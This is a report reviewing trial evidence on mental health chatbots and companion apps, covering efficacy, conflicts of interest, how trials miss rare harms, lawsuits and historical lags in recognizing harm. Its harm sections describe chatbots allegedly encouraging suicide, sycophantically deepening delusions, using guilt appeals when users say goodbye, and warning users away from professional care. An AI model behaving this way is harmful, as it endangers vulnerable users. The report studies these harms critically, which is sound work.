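Suppose a hundred depressed people start using Tansy, the imaginary chatbot, and feel better a month later. People tend to download an app like this at a low point, so many of them would have improved anyway. Researchers can allow for this by randomly assigning some people to a waiting list, since they also joined at a low point.

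Comparing an app with a waiting list does not control for expectation. People given a new app hope it will work, while people on a waiting list have no reason to expect any change and may even put off seeking other help. Expectation can strongly affect what people report, as it did for the tranquilizer patients who had withdrawal symptoms when they wrongly believed their dose was falling.

Drug trials control for patients' expectations by giving the control group a dummy pill. A convincing dummy chatbot is harder to make, so the nearest substitute is something else that might plausibly help, such as a leaflet, a workbook or another chatbot. Birk, Kochhar and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited*, describe research in which the control group received popular online content about mental health. This group expected about as much benefit as people who used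 purpose-built digital programs, and improved almost as much (the effect size for the difference was below 0.15).

Trials that compare a chatbot with a human therapist test whether the chatbot could replace treatment that people already use. Their results depend on how good the human treatment was.

### Scripted programs

The first trial of a mental health chatbot tested Woebot on 70 college students for two weeks. Students who used it became less depressed than those who received a self-help book, with an effect size of 0.44 (Herbener, Klincewicz and colleagues, 2025, *A critical discussion of strategies and ramifications of implementing conversational agents*). *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups. Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, co-authored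 the trial.

Campbell's *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?* summarizes a 2024 analysis of 18 chatbot trials with about 3,500 participants. The effect sizes were roughly 0.3 for depression and 0.2 for anxiety, but neither was statistically significant three months later. The pooled figures are also hard to interpret because the control groups differ. Those listed in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* include waiting lists, books, usual care, no treatment and virtual reality therapy.

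Newer analyses give similar averages. Birk and colleagues cite one analysis of 39 chatbot trials, with effect sizes of 0.28 to 0.31, and another of 176 trials of mental health apps in general, with effect sizes of 0.26 to 0.28. These figures suggest that adding conversation to an app makes little difference. But Campbell points out that in the second analysis, the small share of apps with a chatbot did better than the rest for depression (0.53), though not for anxiety (0.18). Those apps may have differed from the others in many ways besides the chatbot.

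A stricter test compares one chatbot with another. In *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found two trials that compared MYLO, a rule-based program that helps students work through problems, with ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitates a psychotherapist. MYLO had no reliable advantage, but the trials were so small that it could still be much better or much worse than ELIZA. Neither trial had an untreated group, so they can't show whether both programs helped or neither did.

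### Language models compared with no treatment

Nicholas Jacobson's laboratory at Dartmouth developed Therabot, a chatbot that had unusually large effects. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau) describes the 2025 trial of 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. One group received daily prompts to use Therabot for four weeks and could keep using it for another four, while the other group was put on a waitlist. Dartmouth College funded the work.

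Users spent an average of six hours with Therabot. The effect sizes at four weeks were 0.85 for depression, 0.79 for anxiety and 0.63 for eating disorder symptoms, and all three were slightly larger at eight weeks. The eating disorder result is about prevention because, as *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out, that group was at risk but did not have an established eating disorder.

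Campbell notes that these effects are larger than those of common antidepressants, which are around 0.3. The comparison favors Therabot because researchers usually test antidepressants against a placebo, so both groups have some reason to expect improvement. But the people on Therabot's waiting list knew they were getting nothing.

Staff also supervised Therabot. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate responses, such as medical advice. The results therefore apply to Therabot under supervision. Heinz said "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

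The largest of these trials tested Kai, a chatbot that works through WhatsApp or iMessage, on 995 Israeli university students in emotional distress. They used Kai for 12 weeks, attended weekly group therapy or went on a waiting list. Kai did much better than group therapy on anxiety, although ConsultantLive titled its report *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), a second report on the trial covering 977 students, gives results for those whose anxiety was above the clinical cutoff at the start. By the end, 57% of those using Kai had fallen below it, compared with 10% in group therapy and 7% on the waiting list.

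However, much of Kai's advantage came from other students getting worse. On average, anxiety fell by 0.9 points among Kai's users and rose by 1.2 points both among students in group therapy and among those on the waiting list. The trial began in April 2025 and Israel went to war with Iran that June, so some students may have filled in the final questionnaire during the war or soon after. Kai's users lived through the same events, and a chatbot that answers at any hour may well have helped them cope. But the group therapy was a low standard for Kai to beat, since it did no better than the waiting list at reducing anxiety. The therapy groups had about 20 members each, which left little time for any one student.

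Kai's advantage in reducing anxiety persisted three months after the program ended, although 36% of participants had dropped out by then. *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* (Baranwal, 2026) reports that the trial found no serious adverse effects. As with Therabot, people monitored the conversations. Software flagged worrying messages for licensed clinicians, who reviewed them and could contact the student.

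### Compared with a workbook or ChatGPT

Limbic, which makes the British assessment chatbot, also makes Limbic Care, an app that uses a language model to deliver exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, compared the app with a digital workbook with the same course. They recruited 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression and assigned 322 to the app and 218 to the workbook for six weeks. About 83% of each group completed the final survey.

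People used the app much more, for an average of 61 minutes in total compared with 16 minutes for the workbook. Yet they did not improve more:

| Over six weeks | Limbic Care | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in depression score | 2.67 points | 2.68 points |
| Average fall in anxiety score | 2.46 points | 3.13 points |
| Reported at least one adverse event | 36.96% | 38.28% |
| Adverse events per person | 0.62 | 0.72 |

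None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The company's own therapists wrote the workbook, which might have biased the trial in the app's favor, but the app still did not perform better.

Sixteen minutes with a workbook is unlikely to have relieved much depression. McFadyen and colleagues think the materials had some real effect, because people who used either one for longer improved faster. But people who feel better may also find it easier to keep using them. The trial had no untreated group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

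More than a third of the app's users reported an adverse event, but comparison with the workbook group makes that figure less alarming. The researchers asked about any new physical or mental health problem, so the reported events included infections, injuries and stress at work. None of the events met the standard definition of a serious adverse event, though a trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm.

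Using the app also increased people's trust in AI wellbeing apps, even though on average it had helped them no more than the workbook helped the other group. Trust in these apps did not increase in the workbook group.

In a smaller trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to ChatGPT, to no treatment or to ChatMind, an app based on a short form of therapy that focuses on solutions. After three weeks, depression scores had improved 2.7 points more with ChatMind and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT than with no treatment. Both figures are below the 3.3 points that researchers commonly treat as the smallest improvement that matters to patients. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety or well-being.

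The two chatbots differed by only 0.2 points, but the trial was too small to show that they work equally well. The true difference could plausibly be more than two points in either direction. About 37% of participants did not complete the final survey. In the ChatMind group, 39% finished all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group.

Kuta and colleagues told the ChatGPT group to talk to it as if it were an AI therapy chatbot. This in effect gave ChatGPT a therapeutic framing, and it did about as well as the product designed for therapy. The trial didn't test what happens when someone mentions a bad day to ChatGPT while asking for a recipe. It also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Other direct evidence on ChatGPT is scarce. Birk and colleagues cite a review of 60 studies of ChatGPT's use in mental health care, of which 83% involved no human participants and only three were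 controlled trials.

The next table ranks the comparisons from these four trials by effect size. The figures for Kai and Limbic Care are calculated from each group's average scores.

| Chatbot | Control group | Length | Effect size for depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | 4 weeks | 0.85 |
| ChatMind | No treatment | 3 weeks | 0.47 |
| ChatGPT | No treatment | 3 weeks | 0.44 |
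| Kai | Waiting list | 12 weeks | 0.37 |
| Kai | Group therapy | 12 weeks | 0.13 |
| ChatMind | ChatGPT | 3 weeks | 0.03 |
| Limbic Care | Workbook | 6 weeks | 0.00 |

The effect was at least 0.37 in every comparison with a group that received nothing, but 0.13 or less in every comparison with a group that received an alternative. The trials differ in other ways. For instance, Therabot's depressed participants had a diagnosis, so they had more room to improve than Kai's mildly distressed students. But the pattern is what we would expect if much of the benefit came from receiving any plausible help.

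None of these trials was fully independent of the product's maker. Dartmouth built and tested Therabot, and Limbic's staff tested Limbic Care. Kuta and colleagues recruited partly through a wellness app that has the same parent company as ChatMind. Shoshani, who led the Kai trial, is also chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai, according to HCPLive. The second Kai report describes the trial as preregistered, but the registration is dated a month after data collection began.

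### Companion chatbots and loneliness

The best evidence that companion chatbots help is for short-term relief of loneliness. In experiments reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a longer experiment, the companion continued to reduce loneliness over a week. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the effect.

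This is a real benefit, and people in the experiments underestimated it. But a week is a short time in a relationship that companies hope will last for months or years. Someone could feel less lonely after each conversation and still be just as lonely a year later, especially if the conversations replaced time with friends. Shoshani and colleagues cite research suggesting that strong attachment to a chatbot may worsen loneliness over time.

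In the Kai trial, lonelier students wrote about twice as much to the chatbot as the least lonely students did, and their anxiety improved more. The researchers treated loneliness as a baseline characteristic, not an outcome. The results therefore suggest that a therapy chatbot can help lonely people with anxiety, but they don't show whether it makes them less lonely.

### Evidence that moves between products

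The registration for Kai's trial, *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion compared to traditional therapeutic approaches* (ISRCTN), calls the product an "AI companion", as does the second report on the trial. But Kai offers structured exercises from several kinds of therapy and has clinicians on call. A company that sells a virtual girlfriend could truthfully say that an "AI companion" had outperformed group therapy in a trial of nearly a thousand people.

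Review articles can blur the categories further. *The Digital Mirror* lists Woebot, Tess, Wysa and Replika together as early generative AI therapy systems that appear to reduce anxiety and depression. But Woebot used rules to choose its replies, and Replika is a companion product. A reader could easily conclude that the Woebot trials are evidence about Replika.

Therabot's developers have tried to prevent this. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) quotes them as writing that companion chatbots can be highly engaging but "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms". The same caution applies to therapy apps that don't have Therabot's training or staff. A favorable trial of one LLM chatbot is weak evidence for another, because their underlying models, instructions and safety checks can all differ.

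### When the alternative is no care

Many people who might use a chatbot don't have a therapist it could replace. Herbener and colleagues report that only a third of people with depression in high-income countries, and 8% in low-income countries, receive care from a mental health professional. People who seek help may face high fees, long journeys or months of waiting, and some others don't seek it because they fear being judged. Jacobson, quoted in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), says that nothing replaces seeing a therapist in person, but that there are far too few therapists to meet the need.

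For people with no other help, a waiting list is the right comparison, and chatbots do better than that. An effect size of 0.3 or 0.4 is modest for one person but could add up to a lot of relief across millions, at very little cost per person. Part of the relief may come from expectation, but that may not matter much to these people if the relief lasts.

The workbook result doesn't refute this argument either. A workbook helps only people who open it, and by the sixth week people were opening the app five times as often. That difference may matter more over six months than it did over six weeks. The trial is also somewhat reassuring about whether chatbots will keep people away from therapists. By the end, the app and workbook groups both said they were more likely to arrange to see a therapist, with similar increases, but nobody checked whether they made an appointment.

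The argument is strongest for adults with mild or moderate symptoms, because researchers have mostly studied them. Limbic's trial excluded anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm, and Kai's excluded students who were acutely suicidal or already taking psychiatric medication. People with severe illness also go without care, but a company cannot assume that its chatbot would help them. Access is also not the only obstacle. Herbener and colleagues note that many people with symptoms, particularly in poorer countries, do not think they need treatment.

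Without a therapy chatbot, people are also less likely than before to have nothing, since anyone with a phone can talk to ChatGPT for free. A company that charges for a therapy chatbot, or asks for the trust that people give to therapy, should be able to show that its product is better or safer than ChatGPT. The one small trial that compared the two found no clear difference in benefit.

Herbener and colleagues suggest using chatbots in stepped care, where patients start with the least intensive treatment likely to help and move to a more intensive one if it fails. This would reserve scarce therapists for the people who need them most, but it depends on someone noticing when the first step has failed. Mahat-Shamir, Payes and Kagan (2026), in *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change*, warn that a chatbot can make people feel heard without producing lasting change, and list growing distress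 despite repeated use as a sign that a user needs more help. A professional can watch for that sign in a clinic, but someone using an app alone has to recognize it herself while the app still makes her feel supported.

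## What is known about harm, and could the studies have found it?

Trials of therapy chatbots have mostly measured whether users feel better on average. Few systematically tracked harm to individual users, and most were too small to detect a rare harm even if they had. Much of the evidence about harm therefore comes from news reports, lawsuits and the companies' own figures, none of which can show how often chatbots cause it.

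### What did researchers look for?

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of mental health chatbots built on generative AI. Only two described a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and none defined what counted as one. Most reported no human monitoring of the conversations.

The two exceptions were the Therabot trial and a trial of an experimental version of Woebot that used a language model. The Woebot researchers recorded no serious harm and four instances of undesired behavior, including a message that endorsed being hungover. This count, like the 13 corrections by Therabot's staff, mostly measures bad replies rather than adverse events. A user may ignore a bad reply, and a study that counts only bad replies would miss a user who became suicidal after weeks of faultless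 ones.

Many of the 21 studies tested early prototypes, and the review's search ended in July 2025. Practice may have improved since then. For example, people in both groups of Limbic Care's 2026 trial were asked about any new health problem.

Studies of digital mental health tools were neglecting adverse events before language models. Munir, Dallison and colleagues (2026), in *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, examined 37 studies of digital self-help for young people, published between 2019 and 2024. Twelve studies described how they assessed adverse events and eight reported results. According to the review's list, only four did both, and 21 did neither. Those 21 include the studies of XiaoE, a chatbot for students with depression, and Stressbot, which delivers exercises as messages. Three studies implied that nobody had been harmed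 but did not explain how the researchers had checked.

Asking users can reveal harms that an average score would hide. In a small study of an app called Whitu, three participants said some of its content had overwhelmed them. One exercise asked users to name three people who supported them, and someone felt worse because they could not.

Some researchers may have monitored harm and left it out of their papers, perhaps for lack of space. But Munir and colleagues suggest that researchers may assume self-help programs are low-risk because they are brief and involve no therapist. If so, lowered vigilance affects the people testing these products as well as the people using them. Munir and colleagues did not ask the researchers, so this is only a plausible guess.

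### How a trial can miss a rare harm

Suppose 100 people use Tansy, the imaginary chatbot, and none is harmed. The true rate of harm could still be close to 3%. If a share *p* of all users are harmed, the chance that a group of *n* users contains no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 3% and *n* at 100, that chance is about 5%, so finding no cases would be unlikely but possible. For larger groups, the highest rate that remains plausible by this 5% standard is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

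| Users followed, with no cases of harm | Highest plausible rate | Cases per million users at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

About 105 people used Therabot in its trial, and 322 received Limbic Care, so those trials belong near the top of the table. The last row also shows that researchers need to follow about 3,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one user in 1,000. The 18 chatbot trials in the 2024 analysis had about 3,500 participants in total, including the control groups.

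One case would not prove much, because people who don't use chatbots also attempt suicide or become psychotic. If Tansy doubled the rate of an event from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Larger trials alone would not be enough to detect harm. Five of the 21 studies excluded people with suicidal thoughts, and Therabot's also excluded people with severe depression, mania or psychosis. Researchers had good ethical reasons for this, but these trials cannot show what happens to the vulnerable people they left out. Most trials also last only a few weeks, and Birk and colleagues warn that some harms may build up slowly over long conversations, as a user becomes attached to the chatbot.

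### Suicide and self-harm

The most serious evidence comes from lawsuits by bereaved families. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes a boy who withdrew from the people around him as his relationship with a possessive chatbot intensified. A judge let most of the case proceed. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which had licensed Character's technology, agreed to settle this suit and several others, so no court will decide whether the chatbots caused the deaths in those cases.

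That same month, Kentucky became the first state to sue over an AI chatbot. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), the complaint cites the suicides of two children, aged 13 and 14. It alleges that one minor mentioned an intention to die more than 50 times, and that Character Technologies neither notified her parents nor tried to connect her with help. Kentucky seeks an injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits. The company's bankruptcy will not necessarily stop this suit or Pennsylvania's.

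OpenAI faces a growing number of suits. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (*Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, The Straits Times, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

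OpenAI has admitted general failures but denied responsibility for the death of the Raines' son. *Helping people when they need it most* says that some content got through that OpenAI should have blocked, usually because its software underestimated how serious the content was. But in its formal answer to the Raines in November 2025, the company said that their son had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

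This defense attributes the death to an existing illness, as doctors did with the symptoms of tranquilizer withdrawal. It could be correct, since suicide rarely has a single cause. The 100 referrals suggest that the safeguards often worked, but also that the software repeatedly detected danger while the conversations continued.

A chat log can show that a chatbot encouraged someone to die. That is much stronger evidence of harm than the fact that someone who died had used a chatbot, because coincidences must be common. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 were typical, around 72,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. A 5% rise or fall in that risk would mean 3,600 more or fewer deaths. Lawsuits could not show whether ChatGPT had raised the risk, lowered it or left it unchanged,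 partly because people whom a chatbot helped through a crisis have no reason to sue.

### How many ChatGPT users are in distress?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many of its users show signs of serious distress. The first two columns of the table come from that paper, and the third applies its percentages to 800 million weekly users.

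| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. The audience has also grown, with more than 900 million people using ChatGPT each week by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

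These percentages are uncertain because the signs are so rare. The psychosis figure is 7 users in 10,000. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors would account for 5 of the 7. But the software will also miss people who hide their symptoms or express them in unusual ways. OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates and says they may change materially.

Even perfect figures would not show that ChatGPT had harmed anyone. More than 1% of American adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many in danger. The figures do show how much harm or good a small change in the chatbot could do.

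OpenAI could learn more from its own records than outsiders can from lawsuits. The company reported that an update had reduced the share of undesirable replies by 65% to 80%, depending on the type of conversation. That figure measures the chatbot's behavior, not what happens to users. If the company had first released the update to a random half of its users, it could also have compared how often people in each half showed signs of suicidal intent over the following weeks.

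### Delusions

"AI psychosis" is a popular name for cases in which someone develops or deepens a delusion while talking to a chatbot. It is not a formal diagnosis, as Birk and colleagues point out. The term covers two claims: that chatbots make an existing illness worse, and that they can cause psychosis in people who were previously well.

Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) describes cases of both kinds, mostly taken from the press. After talking to ChatGPT, a woman with severe mental illness came to believe that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop her medication. A man with no psychiatric history became convinced that he was living in a simulated world and began avoiding his friends and family on the chatbot's advice.

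This collection needs careful handling. A psychiatrist and a student who argue forcefully for regulation compiled it, and its list of chatbots includes BetterHelp and Amwell, which are best known for connecting people with human clinicians. It also mixes real cases with tests in which someone only pretended to be ill, and it mistakes one real case for a test. It describes a man as having "stress tested" Replika by expressing an intention to kill Queen Elizabeth II, but he meant it, and he went to prison after breaking into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021.

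Courts are considering similar claims. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who shared his delusions with ChatGPT. He alleges that the chatbot deepened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general demanded that AI companies introduce safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

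Chatbots could plausibly cause harm through sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Someone who suspects his neighbors of spying on him would normally hear some disagreement, but a sycophantic chatbot may give him more reasons for suspicion. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because the updated model had been validating users' doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions.

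But the illness can also cause the heavy use. People entering a manic episode often sleep little, talk a great deal and have grand ideas, and a chatbot will discuss those ideas at any hour. Their families may later find thousands of messages and conclude that the chatbot caused the episode. To tell which caused which, a psychiatrist would need to know whether the first symptoms came before or after the long conversations. The psychiatrist could often work this out from the chat logs, which record the time of every message.

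Trials have provided little evidence about harm because researchers exclude the people most at risk. The withdrawn GPT-4o update might be more informative because it affected a huge number of people for only a few days, for reasons unrelated to their health. OpenAI could check whether signs of mania or psychosis became more common during those days and less common afterwards, although this comparison would miss delusions that take months to develop.

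### Dependence and loneliness

Surveys provide much of the evidence on loneliness. In 2026 the polling company Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

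The researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness led young people to AI, whether AI affected their social lives, or whether something else explained the link. Young people who had friends only online were also more likely to use AI for companionship. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of the young people who use AI companions must have friends. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends considered the relationship high quality, compared with 12% of the Poles.

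*New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), a local news report, describes an international study in which young people's well-being was more strongly linked to safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than to online habits. If a survey doesn't measure these factors, researchers could easily mistake the effects of an unhappy home for the effects of a chatbot.

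Averages also hide the people most likely to be dependent. Birk and colleagues cite phone data from more than 6,000 young Americans, whose median use of generative AI apps was under a minute a day, though a small minority used them for more than 40 minutes. If those heavy users were becoming lonelier, the average might barely change.

The best-known experiment on this question is a 2025 trial by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voices. They also randomly assigned participants to have personal conversations, impersonal ones, or conversations about whatever they liked.

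People who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to finish the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to use it, although news reports sometimes presented it as a randomized result. For example, a student whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week might be lonely, see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT every evening. He would add to the correlation even if the chatbot was helping him.

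The randomized comparisons gave smaller and more mixed results. Participants assigned to personal conversations ended slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but also tended to be less dependent. The voice versions seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, although the advantage faded among heavy users. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether people would have been better off without it. Participants also averaged only about five minutes of use a day, far less than the heavy users in the phone data.

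The randomized evidence on companion products is more favorable. De Freitas and colleagues found a week of relief from loneliness. This does not rule out later harm, but it is evidence against the idea that talking to a companion immediately makes people lonelier.

Researchers could test whether heavy use causes loneliness by recruiting people who already talk to a companion for an hour a day and limiting a random half of them to ten minutes. If those people became less lonely over several months and saw more of their friends, the case for harm would be much stronger. But some might feel worse at first, and the researchers would have to decide how to interpret that.

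### When a companion changes or disappears

People have mourned artificial companions for years. When Sony stopped repairing its AIBO robot dogs, some Japanese owners held funerals for them. In February 2023 Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app, and many users said they had lost the companion they knew. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users grieved for the old model, and the company soon restored it for paying subscribers.

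Knox and colleagues hypothesize that losing an AI companion could cause depression and anxiety, and might even contribute to suicide if the person had relied on it for support. They leave this for others to test. Their examples show that the distress is real, but not how many people feel it or for how long.

Tranquilizers offer a possible comparison, because anxiety after stopping them could mean either relapse or withdrawal. Someone who loses a companion might be distressed for at least three reasons:

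- Her earlier loneliness has come back. In that case the companion was helping, and taking it away did the harm.
- She is grieving for a particular character. Grief is painful, but people also grieve for friends and pets, and few would conclude that those relationships had been bad for them.
- She has come to depend on the companion and is now worse off than before she started, perhaps because she let her friendships lapse or lost the habit of coping alone.

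Only the third resembles drug withdrawal. To recognize it, researchers would need to know how lonely people were before they first used the companion, just as the 1984 benzodiazepine trial compared patients' anxiety with its level before treatment. If loneliness rose above its earlier level and then slowly fell, that would suggest withdrawal. If it only returned to that level, that would suggest the companion had been relieving their loneliness. Researchers could also offer some users a different chatbot. If it eased their distress at once, they were probably not grieving for one particular character.

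The parallel has limits. A user will probably notice that her companion is gone, so researchers can't run a blinded study as they did with tranquilizers. A companion's replies can also make leaving harder. Knox and colleagues cite an analysis in which popular companion apps often answered a goodbye with appeals to guilt or the fear of missing out. Replika users have described guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle. Some of the distress of leaving may therefore come from these replies, and a company could remove that part by changing them.

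A user could easily misunderstand her own distress, whatever its cause. If she deletes the app, feels terrible for three days, then reinstalls it and feels better, she may conclude that she needs it. Many Valium patients concluded the same when they started taking the drug again.

Researchers can use company decisions to study the effects of losing a companion. When Character.AI banned under-18s from open-ended chats, 17-year-olds lost their companions while 18-year-olds kept theirs. The two groups are otherwise very similar, so a difference in their well-being over the few months after the ban would be good evidence of the loss's effect. The site's unreliable age records would weaken the comparison, but probably not make it useless.

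### Delayed care

Some people may put off seeing a doctor because a chatbot seems to be helping or advises them not to go. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. They accuse OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The psychiatric cases include the woman who came to doubt her diagnosis. Psychiatric Times also lists Character.AI characters that posed as eating disorder guides and warned users not to seek professional help.

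In these examples a chatbot gave plainly bad advice, and anyone reading the log could see that. A milder form of delay would leave almost no evidence. Suppose a man with depression would have seen a doctor in March but talks to Tansy until September instead. Every reply he receives might be sensible, and nothing happens in those months that anyone would report.

Company data do not help much in determining whether these products lead people to postpone care, because a company can see that a user has stopped mentioning a doctor but not whether the user has an appointment. Surveys can show that many chatbot users have no therapist, but this could be because they couldn't find or afford one. The randomized evidence is slightly reassuring, since Limbic's app and the workbook it was compared with raised people's willingness to arrange therapy about equally. But both might have led people to postpone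 therapy.

A chatbot can also delay care only for people who would otherwise have sought it. Many users would not have, and a chatbot might lead some of them to a doctor sooner. A trial could measure both effects by randomly giving half its participants a chatbot and using medical records to compare when people in each group first saw a professional. It would need to run for at least a year and include people ill enough for a delay to matter.

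## Does the historical comparison hold?

The comparison with tonics, tranquilizers and vaping fits some chatbot harms much better than others. Officials have responded faster to suicides linked to chatbots than they did to most dangerous drugs. Dependence, delayed care and a slight worsening of anxiety look more like the tranquilizer case, and it is hard to say when the delay in recognizing these harms began.

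### How long did recognition take?

The table gives dates for the earlier cases and adds two more: antidepressants and psychological debriefing, in which a counselor helps someone talk through a traumatic event soon afterwards. Both lags start at the first credible report.

| Product and harm | First credible report | Official acknowledgment | Binding restriction | Lag to acknowledgment | Lag to restriction |
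|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup: poisoning (US) | 1868 | 1906 | 1906 or 1914 | 38 years | 38 or 46 years |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide: kidney failure (US) | October 1937 | October 1937 | October 1937 | Days | Days |
| Benzodiazepines: normal-dose dependence (Britain) | 1961 or 1967 | 1988 | None clearly in response | 27 or 21 years | Unknown |
| Antidepressants: suicidal thoughts and behavior in the young (US) | 1991 | 2003 | 2004 | 12 years | 13 years |
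| Ephedra: heart attacks and strokes (US) | 1993 | 1997 | 2004 | 3.5 years | 10 years |
| Psychological debriefing: worse symptoms (Britain) | 1996 | 2005 (advice against routine use) | None | 9 years | Unknown |
| E-cigarettes: teenage vaping (US) | 2014 | Nicotine's risks already known | 2016 (not fully enforced) | None | 2 years |
| AI chatbots: suicide (US) | October 2024 | None by a federal agency | November 2025 (New York) | Over 2 years so far | 13 months |

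The chatbot row starts in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over her son's death. Her complaint counts as a credible report because it named the product and described a specific harm, even though no court ruled on whether the chatbot caused the death. A Belgian widow told a newspaper in March 2023 that a chatbot had encouraged her husband's suicide. Starting with her account would add 19 months to the row, but all the dates in a row should come from the same country.

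New York's law requiring companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users took effect 13 months after Garcia sued. The median time from first report to withdrawal was three years for drugs launched after 1960. But a crisis protocol is a much milder step than withdrawal, and no federal agency appears to have stated that chatbots can cause suicide.

Suicide is also one of the easiest harms to notice, especially when the family has a chat log. Most of the lawsuits concern Character.AI, sold as entertainment, or ChatGPT, sold as a general assistant, so the short lag is weak evidence about products sold as therapy. Comparable suits against the makers of therapy chatbots are hard to find. That may be because those products are safer, but they also have far fewer users, and people may be quicker to blame the illness when one of those users dies.

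### Cases chosen because they went badly

Soothing syrup and tranquilizers are famous partly because people took so long to recognize the harm they caused. Suppose there were 200 harmful products, half of them sold with a health promise, and officials took more than 20 years to recognize the harm from ten products in each half. The promise would have made no difference to how often recognition took that long, but a historian who studied only the ten slow cases with a health promise would find a long delay every time.

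A fair test would choose products by how companies sold them, before looking at what happened. The 462 withdrawn drugs that Onakpoya and colleagues studied are a broader sample than a few notorious cases, but all were medicines and all were eventually withdrawn. Selecting from known cases can also hide slow ones, because a harm that nobody has recognized yet won't be on any list of known harms.

A long delay between evidence of harm and government action does not require a health promise. Companies sold leaded gasoline to make engines run better. Workers making the lead additive died of poisoning in 1924, but the US government did not begin to phase out the fuel until the 1970s.

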